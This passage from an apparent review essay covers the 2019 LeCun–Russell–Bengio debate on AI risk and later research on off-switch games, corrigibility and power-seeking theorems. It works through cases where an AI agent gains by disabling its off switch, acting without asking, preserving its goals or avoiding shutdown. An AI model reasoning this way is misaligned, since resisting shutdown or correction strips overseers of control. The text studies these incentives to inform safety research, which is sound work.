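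Russell saw "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into the machine. He also argued that people can see the danger without knowing how future systems will work, because it comes from pursuing a fixed objective more and more successfully. So he proposed that researchers stop building AI according to the standard model.

LeCun's most effective reply was that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task "with no regards to the objective". Software that labels photographs doesn't compare 1 − p with 1. This limits Russell's argument to systems that work out new ways to reach an objective while they are running, and LeCun said such systems existed only in games and simple simulations. Neth (2025) similarly acknowledges in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing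 in the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility.

### Machines that are unsure of their objective

Russell wanted to replace the fixed objective with an uncertain one. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out the design in three principles:

1. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
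2. The robot is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

In the thread, Russell concluded from this that a machine should leave alone the parts of the world whose value to people it is unsure of. He also thought that systems that deal with people should generally not use reinforcement learning with a fixed objective, because they will learn to manipulate people to reach it.

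Three years before the thread, Russell had already co-written a mathematical reply to LeCun's position. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out what the design implies for shutdown. It tests the claim that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself, and for that claim it cites a 2015 interview with "Facebook's artificial intelligence expert", evidently LeCun.

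Uncertainty alone doesn't change how a robot behaves. Suppose an action is worth +10 to the robot's owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the robot can't find out which, it may as well treat the action as worth the average, 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and behave exactly as if it were certain the value was 2. Uncertainty matters only if the robot can learn more, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observed that it can learn from a human's decision to press the off switch.

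In their game the robot moves first. It can

- act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth 2 in this example;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- announce what it plans to do and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A reliable human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, three times as much as acting at once. The robot keeps its off switch because the human would use it only to prevent a loss of 10 to them both.

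Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. Writing U for the value of the action to the human, the advantage of waiting is the smaller of two quantities:

min{ Pr(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], Pr(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

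In the example, waiting gains 0.6 × 10 = 6 over switching off and 0.4 × 10 = 4 over acting at once. Its advantage over the better alternative is 4, because waiting is worth 6 and acting at once is worth 2. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good, but a robot that is 99% sure would still gain 0.1 by waiting.

The coffee robot behaves so differently because its human presses the switch with probability p whether or not the robot is doing any good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that even an uncertain robot gains nothing by waiting for a human like that. If the human in the example tossed a coin, waiting would be worth 1, half the expected value of acting, so the robot would do better to act.

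### When the human makes mistakes

Real people are neither reliable nor random. Wängberg and colleagues gave the human a probability of judging correctly. Call it r. In the example the human then allows a good action with probability r and a bad one with probability 1 − r, so waiting is worth

0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10 = 10r − 4

This exceeds 2 only if r is greater than 0.6, which is also the robot's confidence in the action. More generally, when the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, it should wait only if the human is more likely to be right than the robot is, so a robot that is 99% sure will act without waiting for a human who is right 98% of the time.

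Sometimes a machine should prevent people from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and thought it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch". *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related finding by Milli and colleagues that, when people are imperfectly rational, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their instructions to the letter. But an overconfident machine would disable the switch by the same calculation as a justifiably confident one.

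Designers also cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and that its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found exactly when the robot waits for the human in one common model. In this model, the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human tends to err when little is at stake, and β measures how error-prone the human is. The robot waits only if μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. Because σ is squared, halving the robot's uncertainty σ makes this range a quarter as wide.

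### Objections to the remedy

Neth illustrated the problem of human error with an example based on one in Russell's 2019 book. An assistant named Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. On average, booking at once is worth 40, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is sure to be reliable. But Alice might lie or deceive herself about what she wants, and if the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

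Neth's deeper point is that the result depends on Rob's prior, the probabilities Rob starts with. Russell turned to uncertain objectives because nobody can write down human values correctly. If people can mislead the machine, its designers have to get the prior right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think that is any easier. He adds that the theorem assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs perfectly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so real machines could at best approximate it. Neth accepts that such a machine might nearly always defer, but this doesn't reassure him when one mistake could be irreversible.

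Carey showed that a programming error could make a machine ignore an order to shut down. He used cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning what they are. In one of his games, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In one case in ten, a wrong sign in the code makes the machine calculate the −50 as +54. A machine with this error rates the risky action higher whatever the human wants, so a shutdown order gives it no useful information and it continues. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, which is more than the 2 the human can gain at best.

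The simple game's four remaining conditions also matter: it has one round, asking the human takes no time, there is only one machine, and the human knows everything the machine knows. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes the first two ("corrigible" is the usual term for a machine that lets people correct it or shut it down). In a game of 100 rounds, a robot told to shut down after its first proposal still has 99 rounds to propose something better, so its best policy is to idle and ask again. This is the reverse of LeCun's point about finished tasks, because the remaining work gives the robot a reason to stay on. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" solves the problem in that game. If each question takes up the human's time, however, the robot will sometimes act without asking. Most of these failures are mild, because the robot tends to pause instead of going ahead with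 a plan the human has rejected.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell among the co-authors, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

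| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the AI runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. In this example the person is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the AI, yet under the best policy the AI still bypasses the off switch half of the time by acting without asking. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent with an uncertain objective will shut down when it should, but the proof needs four conditions, including that the human never asks for shutdown needlessly and that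 the agent knows whatever the human has observed.

Agrawal and colleagues found that machines that would each defer if they were alone may not defer as a group. The group still defers if the value of the machines' joint actions is the sum of the actions' separate values, but it may not if the actions interact.

The most heated objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called it "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Being uncertain about the colour gives the AI a reason to listen to people, but only until it learns the answer. It would do better to prevent shutdown, find out the colour and then make the paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that a robot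 with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and decide for itself. In the ±10 example, a robot that could find out the truth by itself would expect 6 with its switch disabled, but only 5 by deferring to a human who is right 90% of the time.

Russell replied that the AI in the paperclip story has a prior that gives zero probability to people wanting anything but paperclips, whereas a sensible prior would rule nothing out. He thought that even if the machine settled on values 0.1% away from the true ones, people would probably end up far better off than through their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would stop deferring, even without being certain of anything, once it expected no further evidence to be worth collecting, and that it could foresee that moment from the start. He argued that any learning rule anyone now knows how to write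 would lead it to values far from human ones.

Scott Alexander concluded in Astral Codex Ten that Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. If that can't happen, Russell's argument works. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on the narrower point about the off switch, because a machine's willingness to be corrected shouldn't depend on whether it has learned human values correctly. Russell's design is still an improvement on the coffee robot, which has a reason to resist being switched off from the start.

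Some researchers have since tried to make shutdown safe without relying on the machine's uncertainty. Carey proposed a small, simple module that detects shutdown commands and works even if everything else in the system is wrong. In Carey's game, hard-coding obedience to the command turned the human's expected loss into a gain of 0.9. The gain vanished when the machine could avoid situations where the command worked, so Carey also required that it have no incentive to avoid them. LeCun's comparison with brakes omits this requirement, since a car can't plan a route on which its brakes won't work.

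*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) goes further in LeCun's direction. Its design has five objectives: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. They are weighted so that the higher ones always take priority. In the coffee model, this amounts to penalizing both harm to the human and loss of the switch so heavily that no number of coffees could outweigh either. Nayebi proved that such an agent defers in a single round of the game in which each side has private information, and extended the guarantee to longer tasks and to agents that learn the objectives imperfectly. In theory, then, safeguard terms can do what LeCun said they could, although these are much more complex than the ones he had in mind.

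## The positions in between, and what each side conceded

Nayebi's proofs came six years after the thread, and in 2019 nobody could show that safeguards of this kind would work. Bengio, who took neither side, thought the whole dispute depended on whether they would. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he wrote that it wasn't clear people could handle "the value misalignment problem" for sure, but that it seemed reasonable to think they could in the future.

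### Bengio before the thread

Bengio had come to the subject fairly recently. In January 2017, after a conference on beneficial AI, he agreed with his interviewer that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference (Conn, 2017, *Yoshua Bengio Interview*). He had found Russell's proposals there inspiring. He distinguished the danger of an AI "not doing what we meant" from the danger of people using AI unethically, and thought the conference had paid too little attention to the second.

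A year later Bengio sounded much more like LeCun. When Ford (2018) asked him in *Architects of Intelligence* about the threat superintelligent AI might pose to humanity's survival, he said that he was not concerned. He called such scenarios science fiction, incompatible with how people then built AI, and thought the fear of them might distract from more pressing problems. But he did not object to some people studying the question, and he allowed that things might be different in a few decades.

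Bengio was more consistent in his worry about how people would use AI. In April 2019 Common Dreams (2019) reported his warning to the journal Nature that the dangers of abuse were "very real", especially in military labs, security organisations and companies working for governments or the police. That June he told Takahashi (2019), in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*, that human-level AI could be ten years away or a hundred. He wasn't confident about how humans would use it, "because we're not very wise". He said the biggest risk was to democracy, from killer drones, political advertising, social unrest caused by rapid automation and the concentration of power in a few hands, and did not mention machines that resist being switched off.

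### His summary of the argument

In the thread Bengio set out the argument as a series of replies:

1. LeCun and Zador say that people would be stupid to build dominance instincts into AI.
2. Russell replies that nobody has to build them in, because dangerous behaviour can arise from imperfect value alignment and from instrumental goals.
3. LeCun and Zador reply that people would be stupid not to program in "laws of robotics" that protect humans.
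4. Russell replies that value alignment is unsolved and perhaps unsolvable. A powerful AI could exploit whatever gap remains, as powerful corporations often act legally but immorally.
5. LeCun and Zador reply that people could build defensive robots to destroy AIs that go rogue.
6. Russell would probably reply that those robots would carry weapons and could be misaligned too.

Bengio inferred the last reply, which Russell had not made himself, from Russell's joke that the NRA, the American gun lobby, would approve of Zador's protector robots.

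Zador agreed with much of the summary, and Russell did not comment on it. LeCun corrected it on two points, writing that societies had been setting objectives for "super-human entities" such as corporations for millennia, and that defensive AI would resemble a police force for machines, not an army. The phrase "laws of robotics" fits the op-ed, which cited Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being. It fits LeCun's comments less well, since he wanted objectives that people could keep revising.

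### Why 99.9% might not be enough

Bengio then suggested that part of the problem might be that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing value alignment, while Russell was "not satisfied with taking such an existential risk". The figure was Bengio's illustration, and neither LeCun nor Russell gave a number in the thread.

Two people can accept the same probability and still disagree about whether to go ahead. Suppose that a powerful AI system brings a benefit G if its makers have solved value alignment, and a loss D if they have not. With a 99.9% chance of success, the expected value of building it is

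0.999G − 0.001D

which is positive as long as D is less than 999 times G. Someone who thinks of failure as a very bad industrial accident might put D at 100G. The expected value is then about +0.9G, and building the system looks like an excellent bet. Someone who thinks failure would end humanity, along with all later generations, might put D at a million times G. The expected value is then about −999G.

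No calculation can settle which value of D is right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that multiplying probability by size of loss gives the expected loss but does not assign "an agreed value to humanity's future".

Even without counting future generations, 0.1% is a large risk by the standards governments apply elsewhere. About 7.7 billion people were alive in 2019, so a 0.1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 7.7 million expected deaths. The economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. By the same arithmetic, avoiding a 0.1% risk is worth $10,000 per person, more than a tenth of annual economic output per person.

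*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly tests LeCun's position, representing his low estimate of the danger with risk probabilities of 1%. Even at that probability, a planner in its model who cared about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. So a person could share LeCun's optimism and still want far more spent on safety. But LeCun's objection in the thread was partly about timing. He wrote that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels", a proverbial expression for pointless debate. Bengio thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues".

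Bengio's remark explains only part of the disagreement, because it assumes both sides would accept the 99.9%. Russell saw "no hope" of specifying the right values in advance, which suggests he didn't expect the usual approach to succeed 999 times in 1,000. He and LeCun probably differed about the odds as well as how much risk to accept.

Even if alignment isn't solved, human extinction would also require someone to build a powerful misaligned system and people to fail to stop it. Bengio multiplied several probabilities of this kind, including the chance that existing defences fail, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he wrote after he began to take the danger much more seriously.

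### A careless or greedy person

Bengio raised another problem, which he thought the others had not discussed much. Even if engineers knew how to keep AI from going rogue, he asked, how could anyone guarantee that "no single human will act stupidly" and release a dangerous system? He thought someone was more likely to release one out of greed for power than out of stupidity. He also thought the AI would not have to be superintelligent for this to be a serious concern.

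The outcome could depend on the least sensible designers, which is a difficulty for LeCun's argument that only "unbelievably stupid" people would leave out safeguards. If each of 1,000 organisations has a 99.9% chance of never releasing a dangerous system, and their chances are independent, the chance that none ever releases one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

LeCun never answered this point directly. He did write that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such", which, if true, would rule out accidents but not someone designing such a threat on purpose. Bengio's fear was compatible with the op-ed, in which LeCun and Zador had already acknowledged that "bad actors" might weaponise AI and concluded that in the worst case humans would "have only ourselves to blame".

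He described it as a form of value misalignment too. The interests of a powerful person or company can diverge from the common good, and he cited corruption and companies that lie to sell cigarettes or oil. AI would make this worse by concentrating more power in one person or organisation. His remedies were therefore partly political. He wanted governments to penalise companies that harm the common good even if they break no explicit law, and thought people should try to prevent any person, company or AI from having too much power.

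In his last comment in the archive, Bengio explained why agents' growing power worried him. When the agents were "just weak humans", he wrote, the harm from a mistake or a badly written law was always limited and local. More capable agents can more easily exploit a misaligned objective, and each failure does more damage, until it may threaten all of society. People then have little warning or time to react.

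Bengio was replying to LeCun's view that people can correct objectives when bad effects emerge. The harm done before a correction is roughly the harm per day multiplied by the number of days it takes to notice and fix the problem. If a system becomes a thousand times as powerful and people respond no faster, a mistake does about a thousand times as much harm. LeCun's method works as long as society can survive the first mistake.

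### Rossi's optimism and Mallah's doubts

Rossi agreed with Russell that value alignment was unsolved, but was more hopeful. She thought that "a suitable combination of symbolic reasoning and various forms of machine learning" could make AI more capable and bring it closer to human values. Symbolic reasoning means working from explicit rules, such as "never injure a person to complete an errand", while machine learning picks up patterns from examples.

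Rossi had cared about the problem for years. One of the principles from the 2017 conference was that designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous AI is aligned with human values. In the Future of Life Institute's *Francesca Rossi Interview* (2017), she called this principle the one "closest to my heart". Bengio signed the same principles but thought "assured" was too strong a word.

*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes two systems that show what Rossi had in mind. The first, which is rule-based, stores a person's preferences and a set of ethical priorities as lists of conditional statements, such as "if the car is a convertible, prefer red", and calculates how far apart the two lists are. If they are close enough, the system follows the person's preferences. If they aren't, it works down the person's ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise.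 A coffee robot built this way might rank "disable the human and fetch the coffee" first, reject it as too far from the ethical ranking, and choose a slower delivery.

The second system learns from examples. A parent shows a film recommender which films a child may watch, and the recommender learns those limits before it learns from the child's ratings. Its designer can adjust how much weight the limits get. At one extreme, the system ignores them completely, so its safety depends on the person who chooses the weight.

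Rossi recommended combining rules with learning, but one of these systems used only rules and the other only learning. The research she was optimistic about was at an early stage. Rossi and Mattei wrote that it was not yet clear how to compare or combine goals and ethical limits when one was written as rules and the other was learned from data. In *AI Ethics*, a lecture in Milan a week before the op-ed appeared, Rossi (2019) sketched a possible answer, in which a fast part of the system learns from data and a slow part reasons from rules, taking over when the fast part is not confident enough. She listed losing control of superintelligence as a long-term concern, but left open where the values should come from.

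Mallah replied that there were "too many caveats" to add each one to an objective function. That objection applies mainly to the half of Rossi's plan that uses rules. The learned half is meant to cover cases nobody thought to write down. But a system that learns from examples has to extrapolate when a situation is unlike any of them, and a powerful machine may create such situations itself.

Mallah, who according to SCAI has focused on advanced AI safety since 2010 and also has expertise in product management, also argued that there were "strong socioeconomic drives" to make money from AI before it was sufficiently safe. This would hold even if Rossi's research succeeded, because a company can know how to make a product safe and still sell it before doing so. Like Bengio's example of a greedy individual, it explains how people could release a badly designed machine without being stupid.

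### What the speakers conceded

Zador made the plainest concession when he replied to Bengio, "I agree value alignment is important, and that it is not a solved problem." The op-ed had warned of "unknown unknowns" but had not mentioned value alignment. Zador added that new technologies often have profound effects that nobody intended, and said he had been surprised by how social media disrupted politics. He still thought killer robots were a distraction.

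LeCun wrote that "designing good objectives is hard" and that there would be mistakes, "no doubt", as there had been with early jetliners that lost their wings. Later he listed four points on which he thought he and Russell might agree:

- nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives;
- objective functions must therefore be updatable;
- people must update them whenever bad effects emerge;
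- there should be an easy way to train minor parts of an objective through interaction, much as adults educate children.

LeCun already believed most of this. In his first reply, he had called for a way to add new terms to the objective. But the first point is hard to reconcile with his claim that only very stupid people would give a powerful machine a bad objective. If the consequences of an objective are unpredictable, clever and careful people will sometimes choose bad ones. His case then depends on whether they can correct the objective afterwards.

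Bengio agreed with LeCun that people have "much more control over machines than humans", because they can design and train a machine's objective function. He also conceded that machines of the kind Russell feared were "not for tomorrow", and that the real problems were quite different from the Terminator scenarios in the media. But he found it hard "to completely deny" the possibility that an AI that surpassed human intellectual power might foil attempts to give it a harmless objective. He also liked Russell's idea of a machine that acts cautiously because it is uncertain about the harm it might do.

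Russell conceded nothing about AI in the archived thread. He came closest when LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks. "Fortunately they were able to reset it," Russell wrote, admitting that people had corrected a bad objective in a very powerful system. But he added that Facebook was presumably still optimising some other fixed objective, inside a company that nobody could switch off. He also accepted that, because pollution is relatively easy to measure, governments can correct for it through taxes or fines "unless the offender is too powerful". Russell thus allowed that LeCun's method sometimes works, but he treated these cases as exceptions and thought the manipulation of people's preferences would be much harder to measure or tax.

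He also left some objections unanswered. He defended his result "in the MDP as I defined it" but did not say how often real machines would face a similar choice, and the archive contains no reply from him to LeCun's point that almost no AI system of the time was autonomous. But his not replying in a Facebook thread is weak evidence that he agreed. In his review, Turner did not think anybody had significantly changed their mind.

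### The disagreement as LeCun stated it

After listing points of agreement, LeCun wrote that the remaining disagreement was perhaps about how likely people were to "inadvertently" build a system powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence, with an objective that was both badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

The word "inadvertently" leaves out Bengio's greedy individual, who would knowingly release a dangerous system. The accident LeCun described would require one system to meet three conditions: its objective is bad, people can't change it, and the system is powerful enough to be an existential threat. If these conditions were independent and each had a probability of 10%, the chance of all three would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which happens to be the risk Bengio thought LeCun would accept.

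But Russell's argument implies that they are not independent. LeCun's "(somehow)" suggests he could not see why an objective would ever be impossible to change. The coffee robot illustrates one reason, since a capable machine with a fixed objective gains by preventing people from changing that objective. If 90% of powerful systems with bad objectives prevented such changes, the chance of all three would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%, nine times as high.

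## Is seeking power the best strategy for most goals?

The 90% in that calculation is only an illustration. Nobody in the thread could have given a real figure, because Russell had proved his point for only one robot with one goal. Checking Olds's broader claim about "almost any" goal requires deciding what a goal is and how to count goals, and much of the later dispute is about those two decisions.

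### Shuffling the rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to answer this question. The researchers took a Markov decision process, removed its reward function, and asked which policy would be optimal for each possible reward function. They published a revised version in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

In this model, a goal is a list of numbers, called rewards, with one for each state the world can be in. The agent tries to spend its time in states with high rewards.

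Suppose that the agent will end up in one of n + 1 lasting states, that one of them is "off", and that it can reach any of the others by staying on. Suppose also that it cares only about the long run, so that it heads for whichever end state has the highest reward. If each end state is equally likely to be the best, "off" is best with probability 1/(n + 1), and staying on is the right choice with probability

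n/(n + 1)

If there is one alternative to "off", staying on is better for half of reward assignments. With two alternatives it is better for two thirds, and with 99 it is better for 99%. The share rises because each alternative is another state that could have the highest reward, not because the agent attaches special value to existing.

Turner and colleagues did not need to assume that every state is equally likely to be best. If a reward function makes "off" the best end state, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for a particular other end state produces a function that favours staying on. The swap never turns two different functions into the same one, so among all the ways to arrange a given set of rewards across the states, those that favour "off" cannot outnumber those that favour staying on. With three end states and rewards of 3, 2 and 1, for example, "off" gets the 3 in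 only two of the six arrangements.

Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions to mean at least half of the ways of shuffling any set of rewards. They applied the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which a player who turns towards a nearby ghost dies at once, but one who avoids it can reach thousands of different endings. Avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them are unrelated to Pac-Man's usual score.

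### Power as an average

Turner and colleagues also gave "power" a definition. A state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there whatever its goal turned out to be, so they averaged the best achievable value over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest expected total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

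In their worked examples, they drew each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that is permanently off collects the same reward forever, so its power is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent that can either stay in its present state or move to a second state and stay there will choose the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. If it can visit the second state only on every other step, its power falls to about 0.58 as γ approaches 1. Three lasting options give 3/4 and ten would give 10/11, so each extra option adds less than the one before.

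These figures measure how much reward an agent can expect, whereas n/(n + 1) is a share of goals, and an action that gives more power can be optimal for fewer goals. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can still reach any of three lasting states after going north, but only two after going north-east. Going north therefore gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But for two thirds of reward functions north is a detour, because the agent could reach the best state more directly by going north-east. The definitions alone therefore don't imply that optimal policies seek power, so the theorem needed a proof.

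### The assumptions

The model has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it follows an optimal policy. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0 maximises only the next reward, and if rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, it does not favour the path with more options. Turner and colleagues proved some results for every value of γ, but these require one path's options to contain an exact copy of the other's, a symmetry that is hard to find outside small examples.

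The argument also requires that being switched off be permanent. A robot that expects its owner to switch it on again in the morning can still reach all its other end states, so under this argument it has little reason to resist shutdown.

The most criticized assumption is that every shuffle of the rewards counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers do not choose rewards blindly and usually try to specify good ones. They wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, but said that nobody yet understood formally when an agent that seeks power will take it from others.

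### Agents that are not optimal

Real machines don't find the best possible policy, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped that requirement in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They considered any procedure that takes in a setting, such as a utility function or a training reward, and produces a choice. They called the procedure retargetable if, whenever a setting leads it to choose death, shuffling the setting leads it to choose survival instead. If n different shuffles always do this, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. Leaving ties aside, this means at least n/(n + 1) of the settings lead to survival, the same bound as before.

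One example is an agent that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses death only if the number is 1. Another ignores its setting and picks at random between death, an apple and a cherry, so it survives two times in three even though it doesn't want anything. In this theorem, to "tend to seek power" means only that the agent survives in most of the outcomes or under most of the settings.

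Turner and Tadepalli also described a "stubborn" procedure that chooses death whatever its setting. The theorem does not apply to this procedure. LeCun's safeguards would have to work in a similar way, by making a machine accept shutdown whatever task its owner gives it, and the theorem does not rule this out. But Turner and Tadepalli speculated that learning methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, since people want agents that they can direct to many tasks.

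Training also narrows the goals a machine might have. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that an agent learns a goal chosen at random from those that fit the rewards it received in training. They proved, under further simplifying assumptions, that the agent will probably avoid shutdown when it first gets the chance in a new situation. The shuffling argument applies to states the agent never visited in training, because the training rewards don't determine how it values them. The proof still assumes that training doesn't favor any of the goals that fit over the others.

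### Turner's second thoughts

Turner later lost confidence in this approach. Another researcher had told him that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, more like a cheat sheet than a skill, and that studying it would mislead people about real machines. Turner disputed this at the time but later wrote that the critic had been right. He still thought the theorems offered some interesting insight into systems that plan with goals of their own.

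In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on power-seeking theorems because he had thought of trained systems as reward maximisers. In a footnote, he named both papers and called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments".

Turner was mainly criticising a different counting argument there, which holds that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against their makers, because more possible schemers than honest systems would do well in training. He quoted a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. Such networks do learn to add, even though almost none of the functions that fit their training examples would get even half of new sums right. Someone who only counted functions would predict that the network would memorise its examples and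 fail at everything else.

The example shows that what is true of "most functions" is a poor guide to what training finds. It doesn't show whether training makes systems more or less likely to avoid shutdown. Turner's argument also left out the important case of machines that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a reader asked about training AI systems for a very long time to pursue outcomes in many environments, he agreed that this "could be a very bad idea".

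### Random desires

Philosophers have asked whether the thesis holds even if goals really are random. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose makers had no idea what she would want. He assigned each complete way the world could turn out a random number for how much Sia likes it. Every world has the same expected number, each number is as likely to fall above that average as below it, and the number for one world gives no information about the number for another.

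Gallow's worlds include Sia's own actions because he thought a fair test should allow for preferences about them. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π, for example, may prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the planet.

Gallow first shows that in any single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, even if one act would save Sia and the other would destroy her. He found three biases when there are more acts to choose from or longer sequences of choices.

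Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result is worth the value randomly assigned to the world it leads to, whereas an act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability is worth the average of four such values. If the values follow a bell curve, these averages vary only half as much, so the uncertain act is less often the best of three or more options (and less often the worst). In an example with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. This bias does not clearly favor self-preservation. Gallow thought that a novel and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by living than by dying.

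Gallow's imagined agent also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that she will later choose between a and b, and that changing her desires would make her choose a. Keeping them gets her whichever of two possible worlds is better by her present standards, while changing them gets her a single world that she did not pick. When the values she gives all three worlds come from the same distribution, there is a two-in-three chance that she can reach the best one by keeping her desires. Gallow thought that this might make her unwilling to let people switch her off to change her desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute the general principle that a rational agent must preserve its goals.

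Finally, Sia prefers acts that give her more choices later. If she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's, she will probably wait, because she would take today's prize only if she preferred it to all the later ones. This is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. But Gallow denied that it amounts to a bias towards staying alive. He imagined that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately and many begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a whole plan at random will probably play roulette.

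The roulette case shows that keeping options open and staying alive can require different choices, though it takes a contrived game to make them conflict. Being switched off usually ends an agent's choices, so Gallow's third bias and Turner's theorem both imply that agents will tend to avoid it. Gallow's even odds also depend heavily on his assumption that how much an agent values one world is independent of how much it values others. Someone who learns that a machine likes one world full of paperclips can guess that it likes others. If goals have this kind of structure, an agent will usually care more about what follows from pressing a button than about which button it pressed.

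### Which kind of power?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tried to defend what was true in the thesis. He modelled an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events that lead to outcomes. A plan for moving through the tree gives each outcome some probability, and he called this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power, in his sense, if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

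Tarsney assumed only that every outcome is as likely as any other to receive a given value, that no pattern of values is impossible, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. Under these assumptions, if one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position's range of lotteries extends past the second's in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the first, and will accept some risk or loss to get there.

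Survival usually passes this test. If an agent is destroyed, the only lottery left is whatever the world does without it. An agent that survives could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Tarsney gave a similar argument for acquiring information when an agent gives up nothing to get it, since the agent can always ignore it. He thought the argument for acquiring all-purpose resources such as money relied on more idealised assumptions.

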